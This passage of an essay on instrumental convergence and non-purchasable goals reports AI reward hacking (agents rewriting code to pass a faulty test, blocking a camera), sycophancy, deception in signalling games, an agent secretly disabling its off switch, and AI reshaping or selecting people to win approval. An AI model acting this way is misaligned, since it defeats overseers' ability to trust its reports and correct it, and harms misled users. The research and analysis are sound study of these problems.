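In May 2023, Turner himself added a note to his post about these results, calling them correct in their narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", the effort to give AI systems the goals their developers intend. He explained that he had treated rewards as an agent's goals. In training, rewards mostly adjust the system, and the resulting system doesn't behave optimally.

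Thorstad objects to the counting itself. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he doesn't think he was lucky to end up with the values he has. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would greatly increase the number of rearrangements of his values that favour crime, without making him any more likely to commit a crime.

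He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner's theorem implies that most rearrangements favour going there. Developers could then make an agent harmless by telling it about Dreamland. A sensible agent would probably notice that the states in Dreamland are much alike, but then the number of states it can reach is a poor guide to what it will do.

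The same objection applies to using Turner's result to argue that an AI system wanting love or honour would be indifferent to survival. Such a system does care about its own actions, because bribing or threatening people would spoil the love or honour it wants. But the probability of 1/2 requires the agent's values to be random as well as dependent on its actions. An agent with random values might, for no reason, love pressing left and then right but hate pressing left twice.

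Wanting someone to love you freely is much less arbitrary. Suppose that in the small case, pressing left means talking honestly to someone and pressing right means offering her money. She might come to love the agent if it lives and presses left twice, but not otherwise, so only one of the eight sequences can give the agent what it wants. This goal depends on what the agent does, but living is now certain to be the best choice.

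### Ten meetings or fifty

The same reasoning applies to resources. Suppose an agent wants one freely given friendship. Each new person it meets has a 5% chance of becoming its friend, but that chance falls to zero if the agent pays for the friendship.

With its current resources, the agent can arrange ten meetings, each with a 5% chance of leading to a friendship. The chance that none of them does is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the agent has about a 40% chance of making a friend. If it had enough money to travel and take time off from other work, it could arrange fifty meetings, and its chance would rise to 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The extra resources would more than double the agent's chance of getting something it cannot buy, even though none of the money would go to the friend.

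Wealth might also make each meeting less promising, by putting some people off or by attracting people who want the money. But the loss would have to be large. If *q* is the chance per meeting for the rich agent, resources stop helping when

*1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰ = 1 − 0.95¹⁰*

which gives a *q* of about 1%. Being rich would have to remove four-fifths of the chance at each meeting before the agent was no better off than it was with ten. The answer depends on how many meetings the money provides. If it paid for only twelve instead of ten, a fall from 5% to about 4.2% would cancel the benefit.

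These figures compare having resources with not having them. If earning the money leaves the agent time to arrange only eight meetings, its chance falls to about 34%. If it gambles everything on getting rich, and failure would leave it with no meetings, the gamble is worthwhile only if it has at least a 43% chance of success. This is why Gallow can want a billion dollars but sensibly not pursue it.

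The benefit of more meetings also runs out. Going from ten meetings to fifty adds about 52 percentage points to the chance of finding a friend, but going from fifty to a hundred adds only about 7, and after that less than one point is left to gain. Someone looking for a single friend therefore soon gains little from more train tickets, while an agent that wanted as many paperclips as possible would always have a use for more steel.

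Bostrom noticed that an agent with a limited goal, such as making exactly 32 paperclips, could go on using resources to check that it had made 32. An agent that wants a real friend has more to check, because a friend's motives are harder to verify than a number of paperclips. But if it kept checking, for example by reading its friend's letters and staging emergencies to test her loyalty, it would probably lose her friendship.

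The model assumes that the agent will accept anyone as a friend and that the meetings are independent. If the agent wants to befriend Vera in particular, all fifty meetings are with her. She will have made up her mind well before the fiftieth, and the last thirty may put her off. Money could still pay for the first few visits, but it would be much less useful than if the agent were looking for a friend among strangers.

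The kind of resources the agent has also matters. If it controlled a town's electricity supply, it could arrange any number of meetings, but everyone in town would have a reason to act friendly whatever they felt. Some might sincerely like it, but it would have trouble telling who they were. So an agent that wants friends has a reason to prefer a travel budget to power over the people it hopes to meet.

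### What the goal rules out

Goals that exclude purchase differ in what else they exclude. Some allow enabling means, some exclude all help, and some exclude having resources. We infer this classification by combining the idea of excluded means with the debate about convergence; neither Bostrom nor his critics propose it.

Friendship and honours usually rule out only purchase and similar means, such as threats and fraud, as ways to get them. Winning a marathon also rules out only some means, because a game in Suits's sense forbids only some ways of reaching its goal. An agent with a goal of this kind would want resources until it had as many as it could use. It would also have a reason to survive, perhaps a stronger one than many other agents have.

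*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) notes that an agent can achieve some goals without continuing to operate, by delegating them or starting a process that no longer needs it. An agent that wants paperclips could build a reliable factory and then shut down. Bostrom points out that a software agent need not mind losing one copy of itself if another will carry on with its goal. But nobody else can have a friendship or run a marathon on an agent's behalf. If a person has befriended one system, a copy running elsewhere may not count as their friend. The agent has to take part itself, which is why it cannot buy these goods and also why they are harder to delegate.

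Freedom from interference would often be useful too, since developers might switch the agent off or retrain it before it had made a friend. Clark argues that an agent whose goal requires human welfare, and so rules out getting rid of people, can still have a reason to reduce their ability to overrule it. The same worry applies to friendship, because a friend must be free to refuse the friendship but need not be free to switch the agent off.

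Still, the goal provides some protection. If Vera learned that the agent had secretly disabled its off switch, she might well stop liking it. If she never learned, she would be fond of the agent but badly wrong about it, much like the committee that honoured Sally for fabricated data. An agent that wanted people to like it as it really is would therefore have a reason not to deceive them. That reason wouldn't apply to people whose friendship it didn't want, who might include the engineers who run it.

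A climber who wants to reach a summit unaided would defeat her goal by paying for a guide or a fixed rope. How much money can help her depends on where she thinks the climb begins. If it begins at the foot of the mountain, she can still pay for the flight and for months of training. If she also wants to train alone and walk there from her front door, there is very little left to buy.

An AI system might similarly want to prove a theorem using only the computer it already runs on. A proof that used extra computers would not satisfy this goal, though the system would still need electricity. Both the climber and the system need to survive until they finish, but after that their goals give them no reason to.

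An AI that wants to achieve something unaided may find freedom from interference especially useful, because unwanted help is also interference. A rescue helicopter would end an unaided climb, just as a locked gate would, and someone who showed the AI a finished proof would spoil its attempt to find one itself. So the AI could have no use for more computers and still want people to leave it alone. It might even want resources to keep helpers away, although a climber who pays a guard to do this comes close to accepting help.

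A monk who has vowed to live in poverty has a goal that rules out wealth. Wealth would break his vow even if he came by it honestly and never spent it. An AI could similarly have the goal of never controlling more computing power than it has now. The convergence thesis, which holds that AIs with very different goals would all seek resources, fails most clearly for goals like these, because gaining more of the resource would mean failing at the goal.

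Whether survival would be useful depends on how we state the goal. The monk has to stay alive if he wants to spend forty years serving the poor while owning nothing, but if he only wants never to own anything, dying would also achieve that. An AI system that simply wanted never to exceed its present computing power could likewise do this by shutting down, though other goals might give it a reason to keep running.

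Interference could threaten such goals too. A relative could leave the monk a fortune, or his friends could talk him out of the vow. Gallow considers keeping one's desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, so an agent with this goal might resist attempts to change it. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues, however, that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If that is right, the monk could give up his vow without making a mistake about means and ends.

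A vow against having resources may also permit using them, depending on how it defines "having". Medieval Franciscans renounced property but used houses and books that formally belonged to the papacy, until Pope John XXII gave up most of that ownership in 1322. An AI system that wanted to own no computers could similarly control what computers ran, if somebody else were willing to own them and let it do so.

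## Whether such a goal can be specified and trained

The Franciscans kept the letter of their vow of poverty while living in houses that belonged to the pope. A developer who wanted an AI system to seek an honour without buying it would have to word the goal without a similar loophole, and then train a system that really had that goal.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) comes close to specifying such a goal formally. It considers systems such as content recommenders, which can get more clicks by making their users' tastes more predictable. Its method gives an agent credit for a result only if the result comes about by permitted routes, which is roughly what Sally wants from her Nobel Prize.

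### Scoring a bribe as if no money had changed hands

The method starts with a *causal influence diagram*, which shows the agent's decisions, the thing the agent is trying to maximise and whatever matters in between, with arrows from causes to effects. In a diagram of Sally's career, arrows would run from her decisions to her research and to the committee members' bank accounts. Both would affect the committee's vote, which would determine whether she gets the prize.

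In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an agent has an *incentive to control* something if it could do better by choosing how to influence that thing independently of everything else its decision affects. When there is only one decision, the diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through the thing, to the goal. One such chain in Sally's diagram runs through the bank accounts, so she has an incentive to fill them.

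Farquhar and colleagues call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what state it should be in and deliberately acting on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are one example. Few people would trust a developer to specify which beliefs users should have, so rewarding an agent for producing those beliefs is not a good option. Their method instead removes any incentive for the agent to influence users' beliefs.

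To do this, the designer picks a default action, such as doing nothing, and works out what the delicate state would be after it. The designer then scores every possible action as if the delicate state had stayed that way:

*score(a) = U(a, Z₀)*

Here *U* is the agent's total reward, *a* is the action, and *Z₀* is the delicate state as it would be under the default. Suppose Sally has a 2% chance of the prize if she does nothing, 10% if she spends a year in the laboratory and 60% if she bribes the committee. The bribe scores highest under an ordinary score. If the bank accounts are delicate, the bribe scores only 2%, because it is scored as if the money never arrived, and the year in the laboratory scores highest.

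In the paper's example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream cone before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1, because the ice cream will have mostly melted. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing in the way. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns nothing in itself, and then take the short path. An ordinary agent does this and collects 10. If the person's position is delicate, the score is calculated as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path for 1.

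A designer could simply penalise pushing. With a penalty of 11, pushing and then taking the short path would give a total reward of −1, so the agent would take the long path. Farquhar and colleagues agree that this would work here, where everyone knows that people belong on the path. They designed their method for things like political beliefs, where nobody can say what to penalise.

### What the score leaves out

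If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with an agent that took a random action one time in ten. It occasionally pushed the person in by mistake, and then deliberately used the path it had cleared. They consider that choice sensible, since going the long way round would no longer help anyone.

The same flexibility is a fault when the goal is an honour. Suppose a rich admirer bribes the committee on Sally's behalf without telling her. She doesn't have the recognition she wanted, but an agent with a path-specific objective would readily collect the prize, because it did not bribe anyone itself. The objective therefore captures a rule against bribing people better than it captures the desire for an honour that nobody bought.

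The designer also has to think of every means to exclude in advance, whereas Sally can describe what she wants without such a list. If the diagram treats only bank accounts as delicate, a threat would still raise the score. The default matters too. If Sally already sends the members expensive gifts every Christmas and the default is to carry on as usual, the score would include the effect of those gifts. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that dividing the real world into variables is difficult, and that deciding which are delicate is an ethical choice.

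Even with a perfect diagram, the method removes only the agent's incentive to change the delicate state, and the agent may still change it as a side effect. The method is safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that actions not intended to change it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which comes apart if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet.

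Their simulated recommender failed this condition. It chose among ten kinds of article for ten kinds of user, and the users grew more interested in whatever it showed them. Treating the users' preferences as delicate slowed the drift in their tastes without noticeably reducing accuracy. But their tastes still drifted, and they drifted even when the recommender chose articles at random. Friendship may be unstable in the same way, since an AI that talks to someone for an hour every day will probably change what they like, whether or not it tries to.

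The score is also hard to calculate. It is based on a world in which Sally paid the bribe but the members' accounts are as they would have been if she hadn't, and no experiment can produce that world. Experiments generally cannot determine the score, except for effects one step ahead. Developers can calculate it in a simulation or estimate it by making further assumptions. Calculating it is easy for a simulated path and river, but for a real committee they would need a good model of how its members would have voted.

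Even so, the idea has other uses. *Human Control* (2023) treats one proposal for safely shutting down AI systems as a special case of it. Under this proposal, the agent prepares for a possible shutdown instruction but plans as if its actions could not affect whether the instruction comes. An AI that wanted a friend would then have no reason to talk its engineers out of shutting it down.

### Passing the test

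Developers often train AI systems by *reinforcement learning*, in which the system tries things, receives a score, and becomes more likely to do what scored well. The score has to come from something the developers can measure, such as a passed test or a favourable rating. These are evidence of the good the developers want, but a counterfeit can produce the same evidence. For example, a training programme that scored soup and cribbage would give Martin and Vera the same score.

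*Yes, we can! But should we?* (2026) gives the example of a device that adjusts a patient's brain activity to reduce the distress he reports. The device could do this by relieving the distress or by making him less inclined to report it.

*Reward hacking* is earning a high score in a way the system's designers would not want. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied it with programming problems that each contained one faulty test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade code written to get round particular tests, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not do the task. An agent could honestly submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

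Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When Vaid added one sentence saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid did not train any of these models, so the study is better evidence of how easily a test can accept a cheat than of how a system learns to cheat. Two of its results are encouraging. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, shown the same kind of accepted cheat, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. An AI reviewer that read the code, instead of just running the tests, approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats in the record also cheated, even though the reviewer had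 rejected nearly all of the cheats they saw.

### Pleasing the user

Ratings have a similar weakness, because people may rate an answer highly for agreeing with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. In one of the paper's two experiments, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side readily or did not. Those with the flattering chatbot became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers about 9% higher for quality and were more willing to use it again.

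Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared accuracy and approval more directly. They tested four versions of one model: one told to put accuracy first, one told to flatter mildly, one told to flatter strongly, and an ordinary version with no special instructions. On a benchmark where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the accurate version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6%, and the strongly flattering version 8.7%. Then 398 people each used one version, either to discuss policy or to get feedback on emails they had written. These participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others, and rated the flattering versions about the same as the ordinary one.

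A developer who trained on those ratings would have a reason to move away from the most accurate version, but no clear reason to prefer strong flattery to the model's ordinary manner. The comparison is also imperfect, because Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions but approval in conversations about policy and emails, which often have no single right answer. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of ratings of the kind developers use in training. On average, people preferred somewhat more validating answers, but ties were common, and the preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. Ratings can therefore reward flattery in some cases, but they do not do so consistently.

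A developer might try to build a scoring system that ignores the wrong reasons for a high rating. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) takes this approach to features such as an answer's length. It notes that the ideal training data would be pairs of answers that differ only in the unwanted feature, but that such pairs are very hard to make, since nobody can halve an answer's length without changing anything else. Pairs that differ only in flattery would be at least as hard to make.

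Even with better scores, developers could not be sure what the system had come to want. Suppose two systems earn top marks throughout training, in an environment where every attempt at bribery fails. One wants an honour it has earned, and the other wants the medal and has learned that bribery does not work there. Because they have behaved identically, developers cannot tell them apart by their scores, and the difference might appear only when someone offers to sell a medal.

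### Rewarding the process

If a good result can come from a bad process, developers could reward the process. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this idea at Google DeepMind, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an early step credit for rewards that arrive later, so a system can learn to take steps that set up a later cheat. MONA gives each step credit only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the outcome.

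In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but very easy. Its measured score was high, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. Training with MONA produced better code, despite a lower measured score.

In another experiment, the model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the rewritten versions. The researchers had set up the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly. Under ordinary training, the model never mentioned nationality but learned to hint at it through tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English teacher with suspicion. With MONA, it stopped doing this, and its decisions were about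 as good as they could be without knowing nationality.

In both experiments, the reward lost by using MONA came from cheating. But MONA can also prevent a system from learning good strategies, because the system has no incentive to learn those that the overseer can't recognise in advance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a mistake and later called brilliant. The MONA researchers say that their method would be unlikely to find such a move. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' cheating.

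The overseer's judgement also has to be good. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) modifies a third experiment from the MONA paper, in which an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour from examples.

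| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with a perfect overseer | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with a learned overseer (best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

With the learned overseer, the agent did not cheat, but it usually failed to do anything useful. The overseer may reduce usefulness less than this suggests, because Heath trained the agent for 1,536 steps, while the original experiments used about a million. Still, the result shows that a system may rarely cheat only because it has learned very little.

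MONA fits Sally's goal better than a score for winning prizes would, because it rewards steps that look like good chemistry before anyone knows whether they will lead to a prize. But the overseer still judges from evidence. The MONA paper notes that the system still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of its actions, and that the method does not prevent single-step cheating such as flattery. When the researchers let the overseer's approval depend on how the loan decisions turned out, the hints about nationality came back.

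### An AI that wants people's free approval

The hardest case is an AI whose final goal is for people to approve of it freely. Bribes and threats would defeat this goal, as they would defeat friendship. But the AI could still get sincere approval by changing what people like, choosing whom it asks, or creating beings that approve of it.

Path-specific objectives are too blunt for this case. If people's attitudes count as delicate, the AI gets no credit for influencing them, and influencing them is the only way it can achieve its goal. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, built a small game with this structure. One player sees a number and sends a signal to another, who bets on the number. The signaller scores when the bet is right, but one time in ten it can score more by misleading the bettor. With a path-specific objective that ignored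 its influence on the bet, the signaller learned nothing.

*Shielding* worked better. It checks each new strategy for deception and rejects the deceptive ones. The signaller then learned to report the number honestly. But the check went through every situation that could arise in the game, which isn't practical for a conversation.

The AI needs to be able to influence people in some ways but not others. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist and Update*, studied a related problem in which a language model is the judge that others might influence. They wanted its reports to ignore pressure and prestige but respond to evidence. When they trained a model only to resist pressure, it almost stopped responding to evidence as well. Training it on its answers achieved both aims only when they specified both. They had better results with a method that compares the model's report with the one it would have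 given without the pressure. These methods assume that someone has already decided which influences are legitimate, which is the main difficulty with human approval.

#### Changing what people like

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine an AI that can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob doesn't want this, so he rates the first dose of conspiracy content at −100. He then comes to like it and rates each later dose at 100. If the AI adds up his ratings as he gives them, converting him is worthwhile by the third dose. Bob ends up sincerely pleased, and nobody has paid or threatened him.

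The AI could go by Bob's original preferences instead. This protects him if he starts out sensible, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist, the AI has a reason to keep him that way. It could go by the preferences he would have had without the AI, as a path-specific objective might, but then it would not help him improve on them. Or it could act only when every version of Bob would prefer the action to its doing nothing, but then it could do nothing in this example. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find that each either permits influence people would not want or is too cautious to be much use.

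These rules depend on which of Bob's preferences count, but philosophers and lawyers have more often asked how the preferences changed. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) cites Cass Sunstein's view that influence is manipulative if it does not engage people's capacity for reflective choice, and Ben Colburn's view that subliminal influence interferes with autonomy. Both views would rule out a hidden campaign to make people easier to please, but would allow the AI to win people over openly with good arguments. That seems right, since people persuaded this way have their own reason to approve of the AI.

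Another account appeals to what people think about being changed. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) contrasts self-development, which people generally welcome, with manipulation, which happens without their permission even if they know how it works. This would exclude a fully open campaign that nobody had agreed to. The distinction is harder to apply if the AI can also influence what people will agree to, because someone it has already changed might then give permission.

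Nobody could sensibly forbid all shaping of preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) observes that people accept it in treating addiction, for example, and that any design affects what its users come to want. An AI that people talk to every day will change them somehow, so its developers have to decide which changes would make users' later approval worthless.

#### Choosing whom to ask

Suppose 55% of a random sample of 1,000 people approve of the AI, but 90% of its 1,000 keenest users do. If it asks only the keen users, it gets 900 approvals instead of 550. Each of the 900 may have thought carefully and answered honestly, so accounts of manipulation give no reason to object to any single approval. The mistake is treating their answers as the opinion of people in general.

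The recommender in the path-specific study could do something similar. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt treated users' preferences as delicate, but not their loyalty, because they thought it fair to build loyalty through good service. Users who got good recommendations became more active, so the recommender served them more often. Their method deliberately allowed this. A system whose goal was approval could benefit in the same way by attracting people who were easy to please.

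An account based on consent does better here. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) sets out the usual conditions: consent must be voluntary and informed, people must have reasonable alternatives, and nobody can consent to something they don't know about. An AI that needs the consent of everyone it affects gains nothing by leaving its critics out. Developers could also define the population in advance and have someone else draw the sample.

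Choosing whom to ask is a problem only for some goods. If a woman looks for friends in a choir because she expects to get on with singers, the friendships are no less real, because friendship does not imply anything about what other people would think of her. But when people take approval as a verdict on the AI, it often implies that others would approve too, so it matters who had the chance to disagree.

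#### Creating beings that approve

Carroll and colleagues model one person whose preferences change, so their model does not cover an AI that creates new people or digital minds. Sunstein's and Colburn's accounts do not obviously apply either, since they concern interference with someone who already exists. A being that approved of the AI from the moment it was created would have no earlier preferences for the AI to override.

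Requiring consent to be voluntary excludes the crudest version, in which the AI makes beings that cannot disapprove of it. They would have no alternative, and their approval would be like the love that comes from a potion. Sparks's account might exclude this version too, if the approval came from the beings' design and not from anything good about the AI. But the AI could make beings able to reflect and change their minds. Parents also create their children and shape their tastes, and most of us think a grown child's affection can still be freely given.

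Parents, however, cannot predict whether their children will like them. Suppose the AI could simulate a million possible beings and create only the thousand who would approve of it after long reflection. Each of them could have good reasons and be free to disagree. But the AI would be choosing whom to ask by choosing whom to create, so the same remedy of counting only people whose existence did not depend on the AI's choice would work. The thousand might still be real friends to it, but their approval would not be evidence that anyone else had reason to approve.
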